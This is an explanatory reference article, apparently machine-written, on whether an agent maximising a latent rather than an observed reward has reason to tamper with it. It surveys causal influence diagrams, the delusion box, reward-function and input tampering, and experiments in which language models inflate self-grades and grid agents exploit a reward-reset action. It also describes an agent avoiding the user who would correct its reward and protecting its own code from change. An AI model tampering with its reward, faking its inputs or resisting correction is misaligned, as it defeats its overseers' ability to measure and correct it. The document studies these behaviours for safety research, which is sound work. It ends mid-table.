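# Maximising a latent reward instead of an observed one: what intervening on the reward would mean and whether it is a safety problem

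## Observed reward, latent reward and intervention

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer system, the agent, learns from experience to act so that it collects as much reward as it can. The reward is a number. In the usual set-up, the agent receives it at every step, and the designers choose the rule that produces it, hoping that a high total will mean the task was done well. But the total can be high even when the task is done badly, and an agent that maximises the number may then have a reason to interfere with whatever produces it. One proposed remedy is to have the agent maximise a quantity it never receives, the *latent reward*, and treat the number it does receive, the *observed reward*, as evidence about that quantity.

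The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems serve the purposes of the person or group they work for (the principal). Whether it helps depends on whether an agent could also interfere with a latent reward, and on what that interference would mean. Stating these questions precisely requires some terms from the theory of sequential decisions and the theory of causation.

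### States, actions and rewards the agent may not see

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the world is in some state S and the agent takes an action A. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a reward to the state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given what it knows. The agent ranks policies by expected reward, which is the total reward over all time steps, averaged over possible sequences of events weighted by their probability.

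*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. At each step, the agent's reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property) and that the transition probabilities stay the same over time. It does not specify how much of the world the state includes. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the positions of dirt and furniture may be enough, while for an agent acting in the wider world, the state might have to include the whole universe.

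Everitt, Hutter and colleagues drop the textbook assumption that the designer can attach rewards to states so that maximising reward completes the task. They distinguish the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the *observed* reward, which the actual reward process produces and the agent receives as input. To handle several reward functions at once, they write the reward as R(S; θ), where the reward parameter θ determines which reward function applies. If the agent doesn't know θ, it starts with a probability for each possible value and can use past states, actions and rewards as information about θ.

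The agent can see the state in an ordinary MDP but not in a partially observable one (POMDP), which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought into AI from operations research. Sutton and Barto's lecture slides, *Partial Observability*, define a POMDP as an MDP plus a set of possible observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after a given action in a given state. The agent has to work from a belief b, a probability for every state, which it revises by Bayes' rule as observations come in. If the reward for action a in state s is R(s, a), the expected immediate reward of a is the sum of b(s)·R(s, a) over all states.

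In this definition the reward depends on the state, which the agent does not see, and the agent need not see the reward either. It can compute an expected reward from its belief about the state and act on that. Reinforcement learning in practice usually assumes that the agent does observe its reward. The forum post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that the classical agent perceives its reward on every round, through a separate input channel or by computing it from its history of interaction. The post studies a variant in which the agent can only estimate the reward, by running an experiment that may have a downside.

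### A cleaning robot

The following example is this reference's own. A robot stands in a dirty room and acts once. If it cleans, the room ends up clean with probability 0.8. A sensor then reads either 1 or 0. It reads 1 with probability 0.9 if the room is clean and 0.1 if it is dirty. This reading is the robot's observed reward, r. The latent reward, R\*, is 1 if the room is clean and 0 if it is dirty. The robot's only other option is to cover the sensor, which makes it read 1 for certain and leaves the room dirty.

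Cleaning has an expected reading of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and an expected latent reward of 0.8, which is the probability that the room is clean.

| Action | Expected observed reward (r) | Expected latent reward (R\*) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| Cover the sensor | 1 | 0 |

A robot that maximises R\* cleans, but one that maximises r covers the sensor. Greater skill at cleaning would not change the second robot's choice, because the expected reading from cleaning would be only 0.9 even if the cleaning never failed.

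This second robot never learns for certain whether its cleaning worked. If it cleans and the sensor reads 1, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.72/0.74, about 0.97, that the room is clean. If the sensor reads 0, the probability is 0.08/0.26, about 0.31. If the robot covers the sensor, the 1 that follows should not change its belief, because it knows the room is dirty. This relies on the important assumption that the robot's model of the world includes what covering does to the sensor.

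### Reward as target and reward as evidence

The first robot maximises its sensor reading and also uses it to learn which actions are worth taking. These two uses came up in a comment exchange on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. The user paul_dfr proposed distinguishing a "constitutive" from an "evidential" interpretation of the reward signal. On the constitutive interpretation, which he took to be the textbook one, the agent optimises the signal. On the evidential interpretation, the agent optimises something else and uses the signal as evidence to update its estimates of it. He is very probably the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, because de Font-Reaulx's curriculum vitae (2025) lists a personal website under the same handle and a later talk, de Font-Reaulx (2026), *Evidentialism about Reward*, develops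 the same distinction. The talk compares reward to vision, in which a signal from the retina informs the brain about an object's distance but is clearly not the distance itself.

In the comment thread paul_dfr gave the idea a simple form:

r = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²).

Here θ is the quantity the agent is maximising, r is the reward it receives, and ε is random noise with an average of zero and variance σ². Suppose the variance is zero and the agent knows this. Then r and θ are the same number, and a standard reinforcement learner is the special case in which the evidence is perfect. (In this formula θ stands for the valued quantity itself. In the notation used for the robot that quantity is R\*, and θ is the parameter that fixes which reward function applies, which is also how the talk uses the letter.)

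paul_dfr's first suggestion was that the distinction might make an agent more cautious. An agent unsure whether its signal is accurate would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, because it might later learn that what it had taken for valuable was not. Later in the thread, he added that such an agent may have no incentive to take control of the signal, because that would only add noise to its evidence.

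Byrnes was not persuaded that the distinction describes anything in real algorithms. To him, a reward function is whatever function occupies the reward slot in a learning algorithm. Running the algorithm produces a trained agent, and how that agent relates to the reward function is a question for computer science. Given unlimited time in a finite and fully explored environment, most algorithms produce an agent that maximises the reward function. Outside that case, he wrote, "all bets are off", and the agent may not be aware that the function exists. He said he cared what code does when it runs and had no direct interest in how people interpret it. He asked for at least one algorithm of each kind.

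Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a simple example of the constitutive kind. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward the agent will get from each state s onwards. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, it computes the error δ = r + V(s′) − V(s) and shifts V(s) in the direction of δ. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese. The cheese is worth more than the mouse expected, so the estimate attached to the sound goes up. The agent uses r to correct V, and V is an estimate of the long-run total of r.

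paul_dfr conceded that he knew of no well-known algorithm that fits the evidential kind well. He thought BOSS, which keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, could be adapted. He also pointed to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward function without knowing what it is, though the latent value there is usually the human's rather than the agent's own.

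Byrnes's doubt has more force than this reply suggests. De Font-Reaulx points out in the 2026 talk that an agent with a latent target needs no special learning rule. It can feed the noisy signal into ordinary TD learning, and under standard conditions its estimates will converge on the true latent values, provided that the signal is right on average. But the program is then the same whether one calls the signal a target or evidence. This matters for the cleaning robot. Its sensor is not right on average (a clean room gives 0.9, a dirty one 0.1), but subtracting 0.1 from each reading and dividing by 0.8 corrects that, and cleaning then comes out at its latent value of 0.8. The same correction gives the covered sensor a value of (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125, which is more than the cleanest possible room is worth. A TD learner would therefore cover the sensor as readily with corrected readings as with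 raw ones.

So labelling the signal "evidence" does not by itself change how a robot behaves. The robot must also have a model of how its actions affect the signal, and use that model to discount readings it has produced by covering the sensor. In principle, this is the difference in the algorithm that Byrnes asks for, but it is not an example of a trained system that works this way. The talk accepts the general point about bad evidence, giving the example that if the latent value is healthy food but the signal responds to sugar, learning does not converge on the right values.

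The two commenters also meant different things by "success". Byrnes used it for an AI that tries to do what its programmer wanted. paul_dfr meant success by the agent's own measure, which is whatever number it maximises in expectation. The latent reward is a measure in this second sense. Its definition doesn't make it equal to the reward the designers intended, and a robot with a badly chosen R\* would pursue it with the same care about its evidence.

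### Interventions and causal influence diagrams

We need a model of what causes what to say which parts of its surroundings an agent has a reason to change. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a loop. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses Judea Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. Each variable has a probability for each of its values, given the values of its direct causes (its parents in the graph). The probability of any complete course of events is the product of these probabilities.

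An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). The intervention deletes the arrows into X in the graph, fixes X at x and leaves everything else as it was, which means dropping X's own factor from the product of conditional probabilities. This can change the effects of X but not its causes. For example, hearing a burglar alarm is evidence of a burglary, but setting it off by hand is not, even though the security company may still call.

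The same gap appears with the cleaning robot. Suppose the robot has tried to clean. If the sensor reads 1 in the ordinary way, the probability of a clean room is about 0.97. If a technician forces the reading to 1, the probability of a clean room given do(r = 1) is 0.8, the same as before anyone looked at the sensor.

A causal influence diagram adds an agent to the graph. Besides ordinary chance nodes, it has decision nodes for the agent's choices and utility nodes, whose expected sum the agent maximises. Unlike other arrows, those into a decision node show what the agent knows when it decides, and its policy can depend only on that information. In an example from Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, a program recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, which the program cannot measure, so it must rely on the step count from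 a fitness tracker. The diagram has separate nodes for the step count, which the program uses as evidence, and fitness, which it aims to improve.

By contrast, in the diagram that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw for an MDP with an unknown reward function, each observed reward r is a utility node that also has an arrow into the agent's later decisions, because it carries information about θ. The agent therefore both maximises r and learns from it. Defining an agent that maximises a latent reward means keeping the information arrow from r but making R\* the utility node instead.

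Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use such diagrams to look for instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Effects travel only along the arrows, so influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to the reward. They state this rule for observed reward, but the reasoning holds for any quantity in the utility node.

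For the cleaning robot, let A be its choice, C whether the sensor is covered and S the condition of the room. The arrows are A → C, A → S, C → r, S → r and S → R\*. If the robot maximises r, both C and S lie on paths from its choice to its reward, so covering the sensor and cleaning the room could both be instrumental goals. If it maximises R\*, the only path is A → S → R\*, so the rule excludes covering the sensor.

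If the robot can act a second time after seeing the reading, there is a new path from C to the reading, then to the second action, and then through the room to R\*. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues observe that if every path from a node to the utility runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to get better information. So the robot could have a reason to wipe dust off the sensor, but not to cover it, because a covered sensor reads 1 whatever the state of the room.

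These are conclusions that something is absent, the only kind a diagram can support. An arrow from X to Y means that Y may depend on X, not that it must. If the sensor were broken and always read 1, the diagram could still have an arrow from the room to the reading, but cleaning would not increase the first robot's reward. The conclusions therefore rest on the missing arrows, which are assumptions made by whoever draws the diagram. The conclusion about covering the sensor, for example, depends on the assumption that covering it has no effect on R\*.

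The rule still allows the robot to affect R\* through the causal path from its choice, and the design is meant to have it raise R\* by cleaning the room. The intervention do(R\* = 1) would instead cut the arrow from the room to R\* and hold the latent reward at 1 even if the floor stayed dirty. Neither of the robot's two actions does that. Whether any action of a real system could do so depends on what R\* stands for, which might be the state of a room, a person's wishes or a variable in the agent's own model of the world.

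## Why maximising observed reward gives a reason to tamper with it

The cleaning robot had two actions and knew exactly what each would do, so covering the sensor unsurprisingly scored higher. Agents that must learn about their world and can act in many more ways have the same incentive to tamper. Its strength depends on what they maximise and on how much more they can get by tampering than by doing the task.

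### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave several theoretical agents the power to rewrite their own inputs and asked which would use it. The agents are all variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives each a probability, and picks the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do with unlimited computing power.

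The agent's surroundings consist of an inner environment, which produces an observation, and a *delusion box*, which applies a function to that observation before the agent receives it. The agent chooses the function as part of its action. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything. The box represents any means an agent might find of controlling its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

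The reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it can program the box to replace that number with a constant 1. It first has to learn that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Its expected reward is more than P if it uses the box, and less than P·r̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't. The second bound assumes perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. This threshold is two-thirds if r̄ is 0.5, and about 0.91 if r̄ is 0.9.

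A goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but gains a value of 1 the first time its observations pass a fixed test for success. Each step of delay halves that value. The agent uses the box to fake the shortest sequence of observations that passes the test, if faking is quicker than working. If faking takes 3 steps and the work takes 10, the agent needs to give the box a probability of only 2⁻⁷ (less than 1%).

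A prediction-seeking agent gains value whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It therefore programs the box to output something predictable, which also blocks out the less predictable world behind the box. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can, so it looks for inputs it did not expect. It has little use for the box because it can't learn anything about the inner environment from it.

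The goal-seeking agent is the most instructive of these for latent reward. Replacing the reward signal with a goal did not help, because the goal was still a test applied to observations, which the agent controlled. Ring and Orseau support their "statements" with "arguments" and do not claim to have proved them all as theorems. Their result for the knowledge-seeking agent is narrower than the others, because it covers only the version that already knows its environment, and they argue only that this agent will not use the box consistently.

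In the next setup, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learning agent now behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its own code intact. The box already guarantees the maximum reward at every step, so the agent can lose reward only by losing the program that operates the box. An agent that has secured its reward would then have a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its code, which is a more serious problem than an unfinished task.

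### Tampering with the function and tampering with its input

The delusion box does not distinguish between an agent that changes how its reward is computed and one that feeds false information into the computation. Everitt and colleagues model these separately. They start from the premise that the reward usually comes from an implemented reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, which takes in information about the world and outputs a number. Tampering becomes possible when the agent acts in the same world as this process.

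Reward function tampering changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Input tampering falsifies the program's inputs without changing the program. In a hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

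The model of reward function tampering has two reward parameters. The intended parameter θ\* specifies the reward function the user wants, and the implemented parameter θₜ specifies the one running at time t. The agent receives R(Sₜ; θₜ), while the intended reward is R(Sₜ; θ\*). The next implemented parameter can depend on θₜ, θ\*, the state and the agent's action.

A change in θₜ is not always tampering, because the user may be correcting a mistake. Everitt and colleagues therefore add conditions under which the user expects the implemented function to end up matching the intended one, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. The agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by making one of these conditions fail. To identify tampering in an ordinary MDP under this definition, someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the user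 was relying on, because the states and transitions alone don't include this information.

In the model of input tampering, the agent and the reward function both receive an observation, O(Sₜ; θᴼₜ), instead of the full state. The parameter θᴼₜ describes how the features that matter for the task show up in the observation. Some variation in θᴼ is harmless, such as when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers when it pushes the relationship between features and observation outside the range the designers had in mind. The definition refers to task-relevant features because an agent can tamper with its input even while the sensor works correctly. If a robot holds a photograph in front of its camera, the camera accurately records the photograph, but the image no longer contains the information about the task that the reward function needs.

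The user wants the agent to earn reward along the path A₁ → S₂ → r₂, by changing the state of the world. The two models add these paths:

- A₁ → θ₂ → r₂, through the implemented reward function
- A₁ → θᴼ₂ → O₂ → r₂, through the information that function receives

Both parameters therefore lie on directed paths from the agent's action to its reward. So the paper claims that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function (Claim 1) and with the inputs to that function (Claim 6).

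If the agent and the reward function share the same observation, faking it deprives the agent of accurate information it needs to plan, which weakens the incentive for input tampering. With separate observations, the agent can fake the reward function's input and keep its own accurate. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent is in much the same position, since it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of its observation untouched, while their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can only tamper by giving up accurate observations.

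Neither model covers gaming, in which an agent earns a high reward in states the designers scored wrongly. An agent can do this even when the program is unaltered and the information is accurate.

### Rocks and diamonds with a changeable reward

Everitt and colleagues add a user and two special tiles to their grid of rocks and diamonds. One tile holds the reward for each diamond in the goal area, and the other holds the reward for each rock. Each value is either 1 or −1, and it flips when the agent stands on its tile. Visiting the user sets both values to what the user intends, 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start the values are reversed, so the agent earns reward for rocks. The user relies on the agent not to walk around the user or step on the special tiles.

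The observed reward at each step is the diamond value times the number of diamonds in the goal area, plus the rock value times the number of rocks there. For three simple arrangements this gives:

| Diamond value, rock value | One diamond | One rock | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Intended (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After tampering (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best policy for a standard agent is to set the rock and diamond values to 1 and then collect both. From the initial settings, this takes one visit to the diamond tile, and the agent must then avoid the user, who would set the rock value back to −1. The agent still gathers diamonds, so someone watching only the diamonds would see nothing wrong. But it also fills the goal area with rocks. With one rock and one diamond there, the agent receives a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0.

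In the variant with input tampering, the reward function counts diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area, and the agent sees only four tiles at a time. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, where it stays as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having to move a real diamond.

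### When a possible goal becomes an actual one

Claims 1 and 6 use "may" because a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists. For instance, if the implemented function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the diagram is the same. Showing that an incentive exists requires the actual numbers, as in the table for rocks and diamonds, or a condition on them.

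Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give one such condition. (Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward signal.) Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that in every state the agent can take a manipulating action whose expected reward is always 1. No action directed at the task yields more than r_task, which is below 1. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ at each step.

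Manipulating forever gives a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest any policy could get. Taking a task action first and acting optimally afterwards gives at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r_task for any discount factor γ. For the cleaning robot, r_task would be 0.9, the expected reading from a clean room. If the robot acted repeatedly and could always cover the sensor, covering it would give a return at least 0.1 higher than cleaning at every decision.

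These assumptions are strong. They fail if people would switch the agent off for tampering, because the manipulating action would not stay available. They also fail if tampering adds only a little to the reward the agent gets from its task. Such an agent might tamper once and then return to the task.

### What trained agents have done

An agent that perfectly maximises its reward follows these incentives by definition, but a trained agent might not. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that language models trained on tasks with exploitable rewards went on to tamper with their own reward, though very rarely. More recent experiments offer agents much easier ways to tamper.

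Africa and Ting had two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, give an answer and then grade it between 0 and 1. The tasks were judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Training used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that adjusts the policy directly, making an output more likely if it earned more reward than usual. Each run had 500 rounds over 100 examples.

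The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the model graded itself, and that grade was its reward. In the second, called Honest, the model graded itself in the same way, but its reward came from an external measure of its answer. In the third, the control, it gave no grade. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of letting the grade determine the reward.

The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. For film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 in the self-rewarding condition. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Mistral still got 75% of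 its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so models did not always tamper instead of doing the task.

The gap of 0.55 probably overstates the models' confidence. The quality measure for summaries was ROUGE, which counts overlap in wording with a reference summary, and good summaries often score far below 1 on it. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence, because both used the same scale. It shows that rewarding a model for its own grades inflates them. But writing a higher number is about the simplest form of tampering possible, and both models were small.

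In that experiment, doing the task earned nothing once the grade had become the reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a case in which doing the task earned more reward than any amount of tampering. The agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid called DoorKey. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, they received a "satiation" reward, modelled loosely on hunger. Each agent earned it by relieving three needs that grew over time, for exploring, grasping and opening.

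This second reward has a ceiling. Let D be the sum of the squares of the three needs, each of which starts at 0.5, so D starts at 0.75. The reward at each step is the fall in D, so the total over an episode is D's starting value minus its final value, which cannot exceed 0.75. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is input tampering, because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input but not the function itself.

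An agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in total, with or without the reset. After the experiments, Metoyer calculated that an agent with the reset could solve the task and earn at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. The best policy found in these checks used the reset once or twice per episode and still reached the goal.

Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, did much worse when they could reset their needs. Only 2 of 80 training runs solved DoorKey with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, none of the 20 runs succeeded with the reset and all 20 succeeded without it. In one DoorKey setting, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone and all 20 did with the satiation reward added, but only 1 of 20 did when the agents could also reset their needs.

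The agents' policies stayed close to random, rather than settling on pressing the reset button constantly. With seven actions, a random agent would press the button on about 14% of steps, and these agents pressed it on between 6% and 27%, depending on the setting. That was enough to collect 93–96% of the maximum satiation reward. Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards from the reset drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this explanation.

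Charging the agent for each press changed the outcome sharply:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved DoorKey (of 20) | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for pressing it exceeds about 0.011, and the agents recovered at a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1. This is encouraging, but the designer knew exactly which action was tampering and could penalise it. A designer who has not foreseen how an agent might tamper cannot do that.

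Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before the main runs, and 9 of them failed. One was that agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer predicted that 17 of 20 runs would still use the reset at least once per episode and only 3 would solve the task, but 7 used it that often and all 20 solved the task. Another failed hypothesis was that many agents would partly learn the task and then lose it. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first, so most had reached the goal by chance without learning how.

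Several of the other failures concerned "farming", in which an agent repeatedly drops and picks up the key to relieve the same need. This is gaming, since it involves no tampering. Farming was common in DoorKey when needs grew quickly but, contrary to the prediction, did not persist in KeyCorridor. A formula failed to predict how often agents would farm. The idea that farming takes hold before an agent has found the goal also failed. Starting agents in the same room as the goal early in training made little difference (10 of 20 farmed, against 9 of 20 without this help).

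Language models can also get more observed reward than they should without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests four models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. Each environment has an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The nine environments do not include the rocks and diamonds environment, but one, Tomato Watering, allows input tampering because the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered.

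There, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden score, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.7 and 3.6, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both. The gaps for the first two models are consistent with tampering, but all the scores were far below the maximum of about 55 for observed reward and 15 for the hidden score. The prompts gave the models the grid and the available actions but did not explain the aim or the reward, so a model could have tampered by chance, without understanding what it did.

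Misunderstanding certainly affected other results. In a test of whether agents avoid being interrupted, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it. In a racing environment, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, though the Thinking model reached 48 without that instruction.

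Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) directly on the observed reward. This raised the observed reward but did not improve the hidden score, and could worsen it. They attribute this to poor exploration, saying the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and then stopped looking for a better one. These runs seem to have left out Tomato Watering, so they are better evidence about gaming and other failures than about tampering.

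### Whether trained agents aim at reward

This leaves open whether a trained agent wants reward in any useful sense. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that in general it does not. His reason is that reward causes the learning algorithm to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot was probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and put it away. The training need not make the robot want the button to be pressed.

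Now suppose that the robot becomes clever enough to realise that it could press the button itself. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again. But if the robot cares about putting rubbish away, that is a reason not to press it, because a robot that kept pressing its button would leave the rubbish where it was. The robot would press the button for the sake of reward only if training had already strengthened thoughts about getting reward.

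Turner considers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects equally. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that care chiefly about doing so.

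In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the post's claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which train a policy without building a model of the world to plan with. He accepts that AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, would take control of its reward, but doubts that it resembles any real system. He also allows that a trained agent may value reward to some extent, and that an agent that happens to press its own reward button early in training would become more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can understand the consequences. He said he had not yet tried to analyse language models that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. That exception matters more now, because these models' training text discusses reward and AI systems that pursue it, so the models may already have thoughts about reward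 that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

Critics have disputed both the post's mechanism and its scope. One commenter agreed that learned policies probably do not purely optimise anything, but pointed out that deep reinforcement learning typically searches for policies that achieve a lot of reward. This objection is strongest when reward and task differ during training. If pressing the button sometimes yields more reward than tidying up, a policy that predicts reward and acts on the prediction will get more reward than one that aims only to tidy up, so training will favour it. A later forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Agents that plan are the clearest case. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an advanced agent of this kind cannot learn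 from past experience whether to value the task or the signal, which gives it a reason to find out by intervening.

The experiments used REINFORCE and PPO, the algorithms Turner names, but they settle this only in part. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward, and none of the experiments offered that choice.

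Africa and Ting used the grade a model gave itself as its reward, and training made the model more likely to write high grades. It would behave the same way whether it had acquired a habit or aimed at reward. One could try to distinguish these by telling the trained model that low grades now earn the reward. If it switched at once to low grades, that would be evidence that it aims at reward, though it might only show that the model follows instructions. If it kept giving itself high grades, that would look more like a habit.

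The DoorKey result does not fit either side's view neatly. An agent that competently pursued reward would have solved the task, since solving it earned about twice as much reward as failing. But the agents did not learn to aim at solving the task either. Access to the reset ruined their training without requiring them to have any goal, so tampering can still do damage even if Turner is right about what agents aim at. His advice to keep the button out of reach early in training fits this result rather well.

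Models also appear slow to find exploits by themselves. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit flawed coding tests very slowly, if at all, during reinforcement learning unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. This would fit the view that reward can only strengthen what a model already tends to do. But the exploits were gaming, not tampering, and an agent that wanted reward but had not yet found the exploit would behave the same way.

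The dispute also applies to latent rewards. If training an agent on its observed reward does not make it aim at that reward, training it on an estimate of a latent reward need not make it aim at the latent reward either. The incentive arguments apply most directly to an agent that chooses actions by calculating which will yield the most of some specified quantity, and for such an agent the choice of quantity matters a great deal.

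## How to define an agent that maximises a reward it does not observe

An agent that maximises reward has to estimate how much reward to expect from each action. It can learn these estimates from experience if it observes the reward. A latent reward is never an input, so the agent needs a definition of the reward and probabilities that connect that definition to what it observes. The designer has to provide both, or a method for finding them.

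### A reward on hidden states

The simplest definition uses a POMDP. The designer supplies the whole model, a starting belief, and a reward for every state, including states the agent cannot tell apart. The agent uses its belief to calculate each policy's expected total reward and picks the best policy. The cleaning robot is an agent of this kind.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the everyday example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to an anti-malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She usually doesn't see the result when it happens, and may never see it. A reward can be latent even when the agent sees the whole state. In another of the post's examples, a robot has to sort solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. It can see the size and colour of every ball, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier until it runs an experiment. To allow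 for this ignorance, the designer can replace the single model with a set of hypotheses, each pairing a transition function with a reward function, and give each hypothesis a prior probability.

The definition is incomplete because the states are only labels, and nothing in the mathematics ties the label "clean" to the state of a real floor. If the designer had written the model so that a room counts as clean whenever the sensor reads 1, the same calculation would lead the agent to cover the sensor. A designer can avoid this mistake in a room with two states, but nobody can write out a full model of the wider world in advance.

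### A reward parameter inferred from a person

A designer may also not know enough about the principal's preferences to assign a reward to every state. The designer can instead fix only the form of the reward function, R(S; θ), and have the agent infer θ from the principal's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same payoff.

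Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function by watching someone act, assuming they act more or less optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with using it directly. First, a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. Second, a person who knows that a robot is watching has reasons to teach it, and demonstrating a task efficiently may teach the robot poorly.

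At the start of the game, a state and a reward parameter θ are drawn at random, and θ then stays fixed. Only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the robot both see the state, choose actions, and see each other's actions. Both are credited with the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), but the robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen. The reward therefore determines how well the robot does but is not an input to its policy.

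Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP in which θ is part of the hidden state. This POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where Θ is the set of possible values of θ. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ.

They illustrate this with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot starts with a uniform belief and sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies somewhere between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. No more evidence will arrive, and the reward is linear in θ, so the best action is whichever is best at the mean. The expected rewards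 are:

| Human makes | Robot's mean θ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
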